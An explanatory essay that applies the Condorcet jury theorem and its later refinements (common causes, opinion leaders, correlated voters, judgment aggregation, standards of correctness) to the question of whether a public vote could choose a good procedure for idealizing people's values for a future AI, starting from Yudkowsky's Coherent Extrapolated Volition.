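# Can voters reliably choose how their own values are idealized? The Condorcet jury theorem and votes on reflection procedures

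## Idealized values, and why a majority might choose well

Idealized values are the values a person would hold after some specified improvement in information, reasoning or reflection. The idea comes from moral philosophy, where some philosophers hold that what is good for a person depends on what an improved version of that person would want. Writers on artificial intelligence have since applied it to the question of what goals builders should give a future AI system powerful enough to shape the future on people's behalf. One answer is that it should pursue what people would value if they knew more and had thought longer.

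That answer is incomplete without an account of how the improvement happens. An idealization procedure is a specified process for turning a person's present values into idealized ones. Years of solitary study and years of debate are two possible procedures, and they could leave the same person with different values. The public might vote on which procedure to use, but it is hard to say whether the vote would tend to pick the right one, because voters would be choosing before they had been through any of them.

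### Why anyone would look past present values

Yudkowsky (2004) made an early proposal of this kind in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He begins with a man named Fred who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls Fred's request for box A his decision, and he uses "volition" for what Fred would have asked for if he had known where the diamond was. A helper who gives Fred box A has done what he asked but has not really helped him.

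Fred's case is easy because his goal never changes. In two everyday cases from the philosophical literature, the values themselves look mistaken. A woman feels passionately about a cause because she wants to impress a friend and fit in with her peers. If she knew herself well enough to see this, she would reject the passion. A man with $10,000 leans towards buying a grand piano, although he already knows that giving the money to a malaria charity would save more than one life on average. If he imagined those lives vividly, he would give the money away.

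Yudkowsky's proposal applies the same idea to all of humanity. The AI should act on the wishes that people would have if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and "had grown up farther together", to the extent that those wishes agree. Agreement depends on how strong and clear the wishes are as well as how many people hold them, so a strong and settled wish of 10 percent of humanity could outweigh a weak and confused preference of 60 percent.

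His main reason for not building in present values is moral growth. People once regarded slavery as normal, and some people alive when he wrote could remember segregated buses. He expects that some common practice of today will look just as bad to later generations, and an AI that served today's values forever would keep that practice going. He also worries about leaving the choice of values to the programmers, who have no special right to decide for everyone else. On his account, human psychology contains hundreds of separate drives, so a list of ten moral principles would leave most of them out, and an AI that followed the list could protect people from harm at the cost of their liberty.

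Yudkowsky concedes the danger that "what you would really want" becomes an excuse for overruling people. Between ordinary humans, he thinks, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his disagreement should be final. He therefore distinguishes how far a person is from their idealized values. At short distance, Fred would readily agree once someone explained the point. At medium distance, he would need long education and argument before it became obvious in retrospect. At long distance, the result would be incomprehensible to him. Distance also matters for a public vote, because voters can check the result for themselves when the distance is short but can only guess when it is long.

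### A vote between two procedures

Yudkowsky's phrase about growing up together makes social influence part of the idealization procedure. He says that the AI should not work out the person someone would become by making every decision "alone in a padded cell". People influence one another, so leaving this out would make the prediction less realistic, and he also thinks that some social influences make people kinder. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later plain-language restatement, opens with different conditions: people know everything the AI knows, think as fast as it does while considering all the arguments, and have perfect self-knowledge and better self-control. A person could meet all of these conditions alone, so the two statements differ on whether the improvement is social.

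The difference can matter, because two well-informed ways of reflecting can lead the same person to different conclusions. Suppose someone is unsure how much the suffering of farm animals should count. After years of private study, she might follow an argument to a demanding conclusion that nobody around her shares. She might be right, or she might have made an early error that nobody was there to catch. If she had instead spent those years in discussion with people who disagree with her, she might have dropped the error, but she might also have dropped a sound conviction because she was tired of defending it.

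Even a single procedure can lead to different results. In another version of Fred's story, he is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and Yudkowsky asks what Fred would want an AI's code to look like. Fred would need years of education to answer, and Yudkowsky expects that different possible futures of Fred would write different AIs. He calls this kind of unpredictability "spread" and advises leaving options open where it is large. He is undecided on whether different reasonable starting definitions would converge on one end point or settle into several, and he is content with several so long as each is a good place to live. If some end points are much worse than others, the choice of procedure deserves more care.

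A simple case will make the choice definite. Suppose that an AI system is going to serve people's idealized values and that the public must choose, by majority vote, one procedure for everyone. There are two options on the ballot:

- **Private study:** long, well-informed reflection alone.
- **Group discussion:** long, well-informed discussion with people who disagree.

No voter has been through either one.

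In Yudkowsky's scheme, the programmers, not voters, write the first definition as well as they can, and humanity's idealized wishes can then rewrite it. He would delay direct voting until people know enough and are wise enough that their decisions no longer diverge from their volitions. If people today can ask for the wrong box, they can also ask for the wrong procedure, so the fallibility that makes idealization attractive is also a reason to distrust a vote on how to do it.

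Political theorists have long given two kinds of reason for democratic decisions, which List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, describe as wanting outcomes to be fair and wanting outcomes to be right. A vote on reflection procedures could be perfectly fair and still pick the worse option. Epistemic democracy is the view that democratic decisions are justified partly by their tendency to be correct, or in List and Goodin's phrase by their ability to "track the truth". Someone who defends the vote on these grounds has to explain how voters who each know rather little about the matter could get it right together. The classic explanation is the Condorcet jury theorem, a mathematical result from the eighteenth century.

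### Condorcet's theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published his result in 1785. It is one of what are now called jury theorems, which relate the chance of a correct group decision to the number and quality of the voters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it for a choice between two alternatives, one correct and one incorrect, where each person casts one vote and the majority wins. The theorem has two premises.

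- **Competence:** every voter has the same probability *p* of voting for the correct alternative, and *p* is greater than one half.
- **Independence:** one voter's being right or wrong tells us nothing about whether another voter is.

It follows that the probability of a correct majority rises as the group grows, and that it approaches 1 as the number of voters increases without limit. (The number of voters is odd throughout, which rules out ties.)

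For a group of *n* voters, the probability of a correct majority is the sum of the probabilities of every count of correct votes above one half:

$$P_n=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,p^{k}(1-p)^{n-k}$$

Here *k* is the number of voters who are right. The term *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ is the probability that one particular set of *k* voters is right while everyone else is wrong, and the binomial coefficient is the number of such sets. Multiplying the individual probabilities is valid only because of the independence premise.

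With three voters, the majority is right if all three are right, which has probability *p*³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*). When *p* = 0.51, the total is about 0.515, so the group is only slightly more reliable than one voter. The improvement is large only with many voters. At the same *p*, the probability that the majority is right is about 0.58 with 101 voters, 0.74 with 1,001, and 0.98 with 10,001.

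The reason is the law of large numbers, which says that the average of many independent trials settles near its expected value. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, votes that meet both premises behave like repeated tosses of one coin biased towards the truth. The expected share of correct votes is 51 percent whatever the size of the group, one percentage point above the 50 percent mark. In larger groups, the actual share is likely to be closer to 51 percent. With 101 voters, the standard deviation, the usual measure of this variation, is about five points, so chance can easily erase a one-point margin. With 1,001 voters it is about 1.6 points. With 10,001 it is half a point, so the majority goes wrong only if the share falls about two standard deviations below its expected value.

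The law of large numbers explains why the probability approaches 1, but showing that it also rises at every step takes a separate argument. When two voters join an odd-numbered group, they can change the outcome only if the earlier votes were one apart. If the wrong side was ahead by one, both newcomers must be right to reverse the result, and if the right side was ahead by one, both must be wrong. The helpful reversal is more likely than the harmful one in the ratio of *p* to 1 − *p*, which is 51 to 49 in this example. Each additional pair of voters therefore improves the group's chances a little, as long as *p* is above one half.

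A large electorate can make up for voters who are barely better than chance. If 101 voters are each right 60 percent of the time, the probability that their majority is right is about 0.98. Reaching the same probability takes 10,001 voters at 51 percent, or about a million at 50.1 percent. This looks like good news for the ballot on private study and group discussion, because voters in a national electorate would need only a faint tendency to favor the better procedure, rather than deep insight into how reflection works.

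### The mirror image

The same arithmetic applies when *p* is below one half, but with the correct and incorrect options swapped, because a voter who is right with probability 0.49 is wrong with probability 0.51.

| Voters | Standard deviation of the correct share | Correct majority if *p* = 0.51 | Correct majority if *p* = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 5.0 points | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 1,001 | 1.6 points | 0.74 | 0.26 |
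| 10,001 | 0.5 points | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Lowering each voter's chance of being right from 51 to 49 percent, a change too small to notice in a single voter, takes the large group from almost always right to almost always wrong. In the second case, the public would do much better to follow one randomly chosen voter, who would be right 49 percent of the time, and better still to toss a coin. A large electorate is therefore not reliable just because it is large, since size magnifies whatever tendency the voters already have.

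The result of the vote would not show whether voters were better or worse than chance at choosing a procedure. Goodin, writing on the theorem in the journal *Politics, Philosophy & Economics*, points out that if a large electorate splits 60 to 40, then on Condorcet's assumptions average competence must be either 0.60 or 0.40. Suppose that 60 percent of the public votes for group discussion. Discussion may be the correct procedure and the voters fairly good judges, or private study may be correct and the voters fairly bad judges. A bigger turnout or a wider margin would not help to tell which is true. Trusting the outcome therefore requires some other reason to think that voters do better than chance.

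### What the theorem takes for granted

The theorem also requires a correct answer that exists before anyone votes. A defendant either committed the crime or did not, whatever the jury decides. It is less clear what fact would make private study or group discussion the correct way to form one's values, and the correct way might differ between voters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Duncan Black, who rediscovered Condorcet's work in the 1950s, dismissed the idea of an independent standard of correctness in elections.

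Even if there is a correct answer, voters may not beat chance at finding it. They have some relevant experience on many public questions, but hardly anyone has spent years in either of these procedures. Ignorance alone would put *p* near one half, where the theorem gives little reason to trust the majority. A shared prejudice would be worse. For example, if most people overrate their ability to correct their own mistakes, they will lean towards private study whether or not it is the better choice, and *p* will fall below one half when it is not.

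Independence is doubtful too, and the philosopher John Rawls questioned whether votes could ever be independent enough for the theorem to apply. People who have read the same articles or trust the same adviser tend to be right or wrong together, so ten thousand votes may carry little more information than a few dozen.

The choice may also be circular. Voters need some standard for judging procedures, but their current standards are among the things a procedure might correct. Asking people who have already completed a procedure would not obviously help, because the procedure itself, whether private study or group discussion, may have led them to approve of it.

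## What jury theorems say when voters share influences

A secret ballot keeps voters from copying one another as they vote, but it doesn't guarantee that their votes are independent in the sense that Condorcet's theorem requires. Two people who have never met can both be wrong because they read the same misleading article. Later jury theorems allow for such shared influences, and under them a very large majority can still be wrong fairly often.

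### Why secret ballots do not make votes independent

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes causal from probabilistic independence. Votes are causally independent when no vote affects any other, which a secret ballot can achieve. Condorcet's premise is probabilistic independence, which means that one voter's being right doesn't change the probability that another is right. Common causes, which are shared influences such as the same evidence or adviser, usually destroy this independence by making voters right or wrong together.

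Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, imagine a government that asks a panel of economists, late in 2007, whether a recession is coming. The economists have no contact with one another, but they all see the same figures, which make the banks look healthier than they are, and they all rely on the same mistaken theoretical assumptions. If one economist is wrong, that is evidence that the figures are misleading, which makes it more likely that the next economist is wrong too. Influences unrelated to the economy can also link their answers. For example, bad weather might give them all headaches and worsen their judgment on the same day.

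At least four kinds of common cause would influence people voting on an idealization procedure. One is shared culture, since people raised to admire self-reliance may lean towards private study. Another is philosophical vocabulary. If public debate describes reflection as finding out what you really think, studying alone sounds natural, whereas talk of giving reasons to one another favors discussion. Neither phrase is evidence about which procedure works better. A third is campaign material, since both sides may cite the same few findings. Finally, millions of voters may consult the same few advisers, including AI systems. A secret ballot would remove none of these influences, because they act on people before they vote.

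### Holding the shared influences fixed

A standard way to deal with common causes, which goes back to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, is to hold them fixed. Among patients in general, coughing and tiredness tend to occur together because flu causes both. Among patients who all have flu, knowing whether someone has a cough does not help predict whether they are tired, provided that flu is the only common cause. Similarly, votes that do not affect one another become independent once all their common causes are held fixed.

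The conditional jury theorem builds this into Condorcet's premises. Let *x* stand for the facts held fixed, which include at least which procedure is correct and may also include the shared influences. The new premises are:

- **Conditional independence:** given any value of *x*, one voter's being right or wrong tells us nothing about whether another is.
- **Conditional competence:** given any value of *x*, every voter has the same probability of being right, and it is greater than one half.

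The conclusion is the same as Condorcet's.

Conditional competence requires voters to do better than chance whichever procedure is correct, which is a stronger premise than doing better than chance on average. Suppose again that voters overrate their ability to correct their own mistakes. Each is right with probability 0.70 if private study is the correct procedure, but with probability only 0.45 if group discussion is. If the two procedures are equally likely to be correct, a voter is right 57.5 percent of the time on average. But the majority in a large electorate will choose private study in both cases, so it will be right only half the time.

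### Dietrich's dilemma

Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, argues that no choice of how much to include in *x* makes both premises defensible at once. He divides a decision problem into the correct alternative and the circumstances in which people try to find it. The circumstances include all the common causes of their votes.

Suppose first that we hold the whole problem fixed and consider only this vote on idealization, with the culture, vocabulary, campaign and advisers that voters actually have. We can then safely assume that votes are independent, because only private matters still vary, such as how well someone slept or how carefully she read the leaflet. But we can no longer tell whether voters are competent. An observer may see that the campaign pushes people strongly towards group discussion. The typical voter is then very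 likely to be right if discussion is the correct procedure and very likely to be wrong if it is not. The observer can't tell which without already knowing the correct procedure. Dietrich suggests that it may even be harder to establish competence on a particular problem than to find the correct answer.

The alternative is to treat the vote as one of a large class of similar problems, some with helpful circumstances and others with misleading ones. We can then reasonably expect voters to be competent, because misleading cases are probably the minority. But their votes are no longer independent. If we learn that the first 99 of 100 voters chose the wrong answer, we should suspect that something misled them all and expect the last voter to be wrong too.

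Dietrich argues that the probabilities in Condorcet's theorem must mean the same thing in both the competence premise and the independence premise. It is easy to violate this requirement by defending competence with how people do across many cases, then defending independence by fixing the details of one case.

His own case for competence across many problems is also weaker for idealization than for courts. He argues that systematic incompetence would be unstable, because a person who noticed that he was usually wrong could reverse his judgments. But noticing this requires feedback. Judges sometimes learn that they convicted the wrong person, but no electorate has ever chosen an idealization procedure and later found out that it chose badly. It is also unclear which class of problems this vote belongs to. People who are better than chance at referendums in general might still be worse than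 chance at questions about how they themselves should reflect.

### A jury theorem with a limit below certainty

Dietrich and Spiekermann respond by holding the common causes fixed and weakening the competence premise. In their theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia calls the competence-sensitive jury theorem, voters may be worse than chance on some problems, as long as such problems are not too common. Let *p*ₓ be a voter's probability of being right on problem *x*. Since *x* varies, *p*ₓ varies too. The theorem keeps conditional independence and replaces conditional competence with a premise called tendency to competence:

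- On any given problem, *p*ₓ is the same for all voters.
- For every positive number *ε*, *p*ₓ is at least as likely to equal ½ + *ε* as to equal ½ − *ε*.

For example, a competence of 0.6 must be at least as likely as a competence of 0.4, and 0.9 must be at least as likely as 0.1. (For a continuous range of competence levels, the premise compares probability densities instead.) It follows that larger groups are at least as likely to be right as smaller ones, and that the probability of a correct majority approaches this limit:

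$$\lim_{n\to\infty}P_n=\Pr\!\left(p_x>\tfrac12\right)+\tfrac12\Pr\!\left(p_x=\tfrac12\right)$$

The law of large numbers explains the formula. As the number of voters grows, the majority becomes almost certain to be right on easy problems, where *p*ₓ is above one half, and almost certain to be wrong on misleading ones, where *p*ₓ is below one half. When voters are exactly at chance, the majority is right half the time. The limit is therefore 1 only if voters are always better than chance.

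Suppose the choice between private study and group discussion is easy with probability 0.7 and misleading with probability 0.3. Each voter is right with probability 0.6 when the choice is easy and 0.4 when it is misleading, so average competence is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54. The table compares this case with Condorcet's, in which every voter is independently right with probability 0.54.

| Voters | Correct majority, independent votes at 0.54 | Correct majority, easy 70% of the time |
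|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 11 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| 101 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| 1,001 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| 10,001 | almost 1 | 0.70 |

A single voter does equally well in both cases, and a committee of 11 does almost equally well in both. But shared influences limit the electorate's accuracy to 70 percent. The first hundred voters provide almost all of the improvement, and the next ten thousand add about one percentage point.

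As in Goodin's example, a 60 to 40 result would not show whether most voters were right or wrong. Suppose someone thinks before the vote that the two procedures are equally likely to be correct, and that misleading circumstances are equally likely whichever one is correct. If group discussion then wins 60 to 40, she should give it a 70 percent chance of being correct. The vote is clearly more reliable than one person's opinion, but it is still a weak basis for a decision that might shape everyone's values.

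Larger groups can do worse than individuals if competence does not tend to exceed one half. In Dietrich and Spiekermann's example, easy and difficult problems are equally common. Each voter is right with probability 0.99 on an easy problem and 0.49 on a difficult one, so a single voter is right 74 percent of the time, and a small group does about as well. A very large group is almost always right on the easy problems and almost always wrong on the difficult ones, so it is right only half the time. The premise that competence tends to exceed one half fails here because a competence of 0.49 is common and a competence of 0.51 never occurs. Evidence that the public chooses reflection procedures well on average would therefore not be enough without knowing how often a shared influence pushes most voters' competence below one half.

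The theorem makes education and discussion before the vote more important than Condorcet's does. Extra voters cannot overcome a misleading problem, but better information might prevent one. If clearer campaign material reduced the chance of a misleading problem from 30 to 20 percent, the limit on the majority's chance of being right would rise from 70 to 80 percent. Discussion does not violate conditional independence, because the arguments voters share become part of the circumstances that the theorem holds fixed. Dietrich and Spiekermann expect discussion to raise competence in general, although people can share bad evidence and defer to bad leaders.

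We can't determine the actual limit for a vote on idealization from any of this. The 70 percent in the example is an assumption, and Dietrich's dilemma is a reason to doubt that anyone could measure the true figure beforehand. The premise that all voters are equally competent on a given problem is also unrealistic, and without it larger groups do not necessarily do better.

### How much copying is too much

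An opinion leader is a simple common cause. Dietrich and Spiekermann's handbook chapter *Jury Theorems* (2020) describes a model that Philip Boland and colleagues developed in 1989. Each voter starts with an independent judgment that is right with probability *p* > 1/2. A leader then announces an opinion, which each voter adopts with probability *q*. Otherwise, the voter keeps the original judgment.

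The dangerous case is the one in which the leader is wrong. The only correct votes then come from people who did not copy and were right on their own, so each voter is right with probability (1 − *q*)*p*. A large majority still reaches the correct answer if this is above one half, which is true when

$$q<1-\frac{1}{2p}$$

At *p* = 0.6, the threshold is about 17 percent. If 10 percent of voters copy a leader who is wrong, 54 percent still vote correctly. If 20 percent copy, only 48 percent do, and the wrong procedure wins. When the leader is right, copying adds votes to the correct side. Above the threshold, a huge electorate is therefore right exactly when the leader is right, even if more than four fifths of its members think for themselves.

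The threshold falls as voters become less competent, from 33 percent at *p* = 0.75 to only 2 percent at *p* = 0.51. Voters who are barely better than chance can therefore succeed only if almost none of them copy the same source. In a vote on idealization, voters are probably at best slightly better than chance, so one trusted philosopher or one popular advice service could decide the result without persuading many people.

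Several independent leaders are less dangerous than one. Suppose that *p* = 0.6 and that two leaders are each copied by 10 percent of voters. If the leaders disagree, their followers' votes cancel out and 58 percent of the electorate votes correctly. The majority goes wrong only when both leaders are wrong. If each is independently right 60 percent of the time, both are wrong in 16 percent of cases, whereas a single leader copied by all the same voters would be wrong in 40 percent. But two leaders who have read the same material may both be wrong more often than 16 percent of the time.

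Copying can also help. If each voter in a large electorate is independently right with probability 0.49, the majority will almost certainly be wrong. But if 10 percent of them copy a good leader, the majority will almost certainly be right whenever the leader is. In a vote on idealization, however, voters would have to recognize someone who gives good advice about reflection, which may be no easier than recognizing a good procedure.

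### When correlated votes still work

Some kinds of influence matter much less in a large population. Pivato (2017) proves in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* that, as the population grows, the probability of a correct result can approach certainty even when voters' errors are correlated, provided that the average covariance between voters shrinks towards zero. Covariance measures how far two voters tend to depart from their expected votes in the same direction.

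Suppose that we score a correct vote as 1 and an incorrect vote as 0, so that the average score is the share of correct votes. If *σ* is the average variance of a single score and *κ* the average covariance between two voters, the variance of the correct share is

$$\frac{\sigma}{n}+\frac{n-1}{n}\,\kappa$$

The term with *σ* disappears as *n* grows. The term with *κ* does not, unless *κ* itself shrinks.

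In the example with easy and misleading problems, the covariance between any two votes is 0.0084. The correlation is only about 0.03, which would be hard to notice in a survey. But the covariance stays the same however many voters there are, so the standard deviation of the share of voters who are correct never falls below about nine percentage points, while the expected share is only four points above one half. With 10,001 independent voters, the standard deviation would be half a point.

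Pivato also considers voters who are instead correlated only with their direct contacts in a social network. Their average covariance shrinks as the population grows, as long as the average number of contacts grows more slowly than the population. For example, if people have about 150 contacts each, whether they live in a town or a large country, almost all pairs of voters in the country have no direct link. The result allows some people to have far more contacts than others, but it does not cover networks in which everyone is linked to a fixed percentage of the population. Pivato also shows that the result can still hold after discussion if no individual has too much influence in it.

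Ordinary conversation about private study and group discussion might therefore do little harm to a national vote. A single national campaign could do much more harm because it reaches all voters. Pivato recounts Dietrich and List's earlier result that if everyone relies on the same few unreliable sources, even a huge population is no more reliable than those sources combined. His own theorem also assumes that each voter's expected vote points to the correct answer. It therefore shows how local errors can average out, but it doesn't apply when a shared misconception makes most people prefer the wrong procedure.

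### Voting against one's own judgment

Voters might also learn about Condorcet's theorem and change their behavior because of it. *An Epistemic Free-Riding Problem?* (List and Pettit 2003) begins with a harmless case. The members of a group form independent judgments, each better than chance, then truthfully share them before voting. A member in the minority should reason that the majority is more likely to be right than she is, so if she wants her vote to be correct, she should vote with the majority.

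Suppose that 101 people form judgments in this way and are each right with probability 0.6. If 61 of them favor group discussion and 40 favor private study, the 40 will switch, and the vote will be unanimous. The votes are now completely dependent, but the group is still right with probability 0.98, because the original judgments were independent and each counted once. However, the final margin gives no information about the original one, since the vote is 101 to 0 whether the original split was 51 to 50 or 90 to 11.

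This depends on people forming their own judgments before they defer. List and Pettit warn that understanding the theorem may tempt people to free-ride on others' efforts. Suppose a newspaper polls 11 people and everyone else votes with the majority of the 11 instead of studying the question. If each of the 11 is right with probability 0.6, the electorate is right with probability only 0.75. Deference is also unwise if the original judgments share a misleading influence, because deferring would turn a mistaken 60 percent majority into a mistaken consensus, which might look like strong evidence.

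Voters may also vote against their own judgment for strategic reasons, even when they all want the correct procedure to win. Suppose a voter thinks group discussion is probably correct, but would want strong evidence before imposing it on everyone. Her vote makes a difference only if the others are evenly split, and in that case the evidence would be almost balanced. That isn't strong enough for her, so she votes for private study. If everyone reasons like this, private study wins unanimously although every voter leans towards discussion. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the same reasoning in a jury and points out that it undermines itself, because each juror assumes that the others are voting sincerely. In a national vote, a tie is also so unlikely that even a slight wish to vote honestly would outweigh the strategic reason, so strategic voting is probably a smaller problem than common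 causes.

### Three or more procedures

A ballot might include more than two procedures, such as one that alternates private study with group discussion. List and Goodin extended Condorcet's theorem to this case using plurality rule, under which the option with the most votes wins even without a majority. They showed that the probability of choosing the correct option approaches 1 as the number of voters grows if voters are independent given the correct option, have the same voting probabilities, and are each more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one.

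Voters do not need to be right more than half the time. Suppose there are three procedures, and each voter chooses the correct one with probability 0.40 and the other two with probabilities 0.35 and 0.25. Most voters are wrong, but they split their votes between two procedures, so with 1,001 voters the correct one wins with a probability of roughly 0.97.

The design of the ballot can remove this advantage. Suppose the correct procedure is discussion in small groups, and the ballot also lists discussion in large assemblies and private study. If 30 percent of voters choose small groups, 30 percent choose assemblies and 40 percent choose private study, private study wins even though most voters favor some form of discussion. (David Estlund's disjunction problem is a related worry about how the wording of options affects competence.) Ranked voting could help, because small groups would beat private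 study by 60 to 40 if those who favor assemblies ranked small groups second. Pivato's approach also covers rules that elect any option that beats every other head-to-head, but voters would then have to be competent in each comparison involving the correct option. Common causes remain a problem under all these rules, since a campaign can make one wrong procedure more popular than the right one.

### Voting on criteria instead of whole procedures

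The public could also vote on what a good procedure must do and use the answers to choose one. Suppose that group discussion is the correct choice if and only if it catches errors that people would miss alone and leaves their sound convictions intact. Otherwise, private study is correct.

Suppose that group discussion in fact meets both criteria, and that each voter has an independent 0.65 probability of judging each one correctly. A voter will favor discussion only if she thinks it meets both, which has a probability of 0.65 × 0.65, or about 0.42. In a single vote on the whole procedure, a large electorate would therefore reject discussion by about 58 percent to 42 percent, even though voters are well above chance on each criterion. If they instead voted separately on whether discussion meets each criterion, about 65 percent would vote yes each time, and discussion would be chosen.

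This problem belongs to judgment aggregation, the study of how groups should combine judgments on connected questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls a vote on the criteria the premise-based procedure and a vote on the final question the conclusion-based procedure. In this example, the vote on the final question would reject discussion whatever the facts were. About 23 percent would approve discussion if it met only one criterion, and about 12 percent if it met neither. Rejection would be correct in those cases, but only because the vote always gives that answer. A majority would approve a procedure that meets both criteria only if voters were right on each with probability above about 0.71. With three criteria, the threshold would be about 0.79.

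Separate votes on each criterion do worse than a single vote when most people wrongly believe that a criterion holds. Suppose that discussion catches errors but also wears down sound convictions, and that a misleading campaign has convinced 60 percent of voters that it leaves sound convictions intact. If 65 percent recognize that it catches errors, both criteria win a majority and the public wrongly adopts discussion. In a single vote, only about 39 percent would accept both criteria, so discussion would rightly lose. The single vote would succeed here because requiring two favorable judgments makes approval difficult, even though most voters missed the problem.

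Shared influences can also reduce reliability more when the result depends on two majorities instead of one. Suppose that discussion meets both criteria, and that the question about each is easy with probability 0.7 and misleading with probability 0.3. If different influences affect the two questions independently, both majorities are right only 49 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7). A single vote on the whole procedure, with the same 70 percent chance of an easy question, would be right 70 percent of the time. Separate votes would match that if a single campaign made both questions easy or both misleading.

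According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the choice between the two methods depends roughly on what voters are competent to judge. A person who can recognize a good meal may not know which ingredients made it good, so she would do better to judge the meal. People voting on how to idealize their values haven't experienced the result. But many have had a friend point out a mistake, or have given up a point because an argument went on too long, which is a reason to ask them about the criteria.

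However, someone has to decide which criteria go on the ballot. Suppose a good procedure must also let people stop reflecting without penalty, but the ballot omits this criterion. Large majorities could then judge both listed criteria correctly and still adopt a procedure that nobody can leave without penalty. A voter who considered the procedure as a whole might have noticed this flaw.

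## What would make one procedure the correct choice

The calculations so far assume that either private study or group discussion is the correct procedure, without specifying what would make it correct. The standard of correctness affects the results, because the same votes can count as a success by one standard and a failure by another.

### Why the correct answer cannot depend on the vote

In *Information, Individual Errors, and Collective Performance*, the political scientist Nicholas Miller (1996) compared students' scores on 127 multiple-choice tests from his undergraduate classes with the scores of an imaginary student who always gave the class's most popular answer. The students averaged about 62 percent correct, while the imaginary student averaged about 87 percent and beat the class average on every test.

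The comparison works because Miller had an answer key. If he had instead defined the right answer to each question as the most popular one, the imaginary student would have scored 100 percent every time, even on trick questions that misled most of the class. Miller would then have learned nothing from the score about what his students knew.

Jury theorems need a process-independent standard, which is a fact about which option is correct that does not depend on the vote or the discussion before it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the reliance on such facts as the central philosophical commitment of jury theorems. The facts may be logical, empirical or normative (about what is good or what people ought to do). Choosing between private study and group discussion would raise at least the empirical question of whether discussion catches more errors and the partly normative question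 of whether a person who gives up a conviction during discussion has lost something or improved.

This may seem to commit anyone who defends the vote to moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. It doesn't. Constructivists hold that moral facts depend on people's attitudes or agreements, and the Stanford Encyclopedia points out that facts of this kind would serve a jury theorem perfectly well, as long as the society constructed them before the decision. A defender of the vote therefore has several standards to choose from:

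| Standard | What would make group discussion correct | Same answer for every voter? | Could the majority be wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind-independent moral truth | It is more likely to lead people to the truth | Yes | Yes |
| Social standard that predates the vote | It better meets requirements that the society already accepts | Yes | Yes |
| The procedure right for each voter | It suits most voters | No | Yes |
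| Whatever the vote selects | It wins | Yes | No |

If there are mind-independent truths about moral questions, such as how much the suffering of farm animals counts, then the better procedure is the one more likely to lead people to them. Condorcet's theorem fits this case well, since one procedure is correct for everyone and no vote can change which one it is. But even all the evidence available to a group may not settle which procedure is correct, and then no number of voters can be sure of choosing it, however well they interpret the evidence.

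A social standard is less ambitious. Suppose a country decided years ago that any official form of moral education must correct factual mistakes and leave people free to stop. Someone who doubts that there are moral truths can still agree that one procedure, say group discussion, meets these requirements better than another, say private study. But if the campaign before the vote changes what people mean by good reflection, the voters are partly setting the standard by which their choice will be judged. A society that has never thought about idealization may also have no definite standard for it, and an old standard may be a bad one. A society that accepted slavery could have accepted a standard of reflection that protected slavery from criticism, and a vote that tracked that standard would have been correct only in the sense that it matched the standard.

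The correct procedure could also be the one most people already prefer. That preference exists before the vote, and the vote could fail to reflect it, for example because turnout is low. But this standard defeats the purpose of idealizing, which is to fix mistaken preferences such as Fred's for box A.

### Why the winner cannot be correct by definition

Suppose, finally, that the correct procedure is by definition whichever one wins the vote. The probability of a correct result is then 1 whether the electorate has one voter or ten million, so adding voters or educating them cannot improve it.

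Both of Condorcet's premises also lose their meaning. A voter's competence becomes her probability of ending up on the winning side. On average this is always above one half, because the winning side is the larger one, so the premise holds even if everyone votes by tossing a coin. Independence fails trivially, because whether one vote is correct now depends on all the others. A voter who wanted to vote correctly would have no reason to think about reflection and would instead try to guess how everyone else will vote.

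A more sensible idea is that people ought to accept whichever procedure wins because the vote gave everyone an equal say. This is the fairness side of List and Goodin's distinction. It may be a good reason to hold the vote and abide by the result, but the jury theorem does not support it.

### When different procedures suit different voters

The assumption that one reflection procedure is correct for everyone is not very plausible. A person who gives in easily under social pressure may need years alone, while a stubborn person may need company. The mathematics is the same whether the better procedure varies from voter to voter because their interests differ or because normative facts are themselves relative to a person, as some philosophers believe.

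In 1986, Miller extended Condorcet's theorem to voters with conflicting interests, to answer the objection that such conflict leaves political choices without a correct answer. He divides voters into two groups according to which option serves their true interests. A voter's competence is the probability that she votes for the option that serves her true interests, and the result counts as correct if it serves the larger group. List and Spiekermann (2016), in *The Condorcet jury theorem and voter-specific truth*, likewise replace Condorcet's single truth with one truth for each voter.

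Miller defines a voter's true interest as the preference she would have if she were completely informed. This definition is reasonable for a tax referendum, but a completely informed preference is already idealized, so using it to define the best idealization procedure could lead to a regress. For now, we can assume there is a fact about which procedure suits each voter.

Let *q* be the share of voters whom group discussion suits, and let every voter have competence *p*. Discussion gets votes from people whom it suits and who judge correctly, and also from people who need private study but judge incorrectly. Its expected share of the vote is

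$$qp+(1-q)(1-p)$$

With *q* = *p* = 0.6, 36 percent of the electorate votes for discussion correctly and 16 percent votes for it by mistake, so discussion wins with 52 percent. Although 40 percent of voters vote against their own interests, most of the mistakes cancel out.

Rearranging the formula shows how much of the majority's lead survives:

$$qp+(1-q)(1-p)=\tfrac12+(2p-1)\left(q-\tfrac12\right)$$

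Discussion suits 60% of the voters, 10 points more than half. At *p* = 0.6, the factor 2*p* − 1 is 0.2, which shrinks those 10 points to 2, so discussion can expect 52% of the votes. Miller calls this an attenuation effect. If all voters are equally competent and better than chance, errors shrink the majority's expected lead but never reverse it, so a large enough electorate will almost certainly choose the procedure that suits most people.

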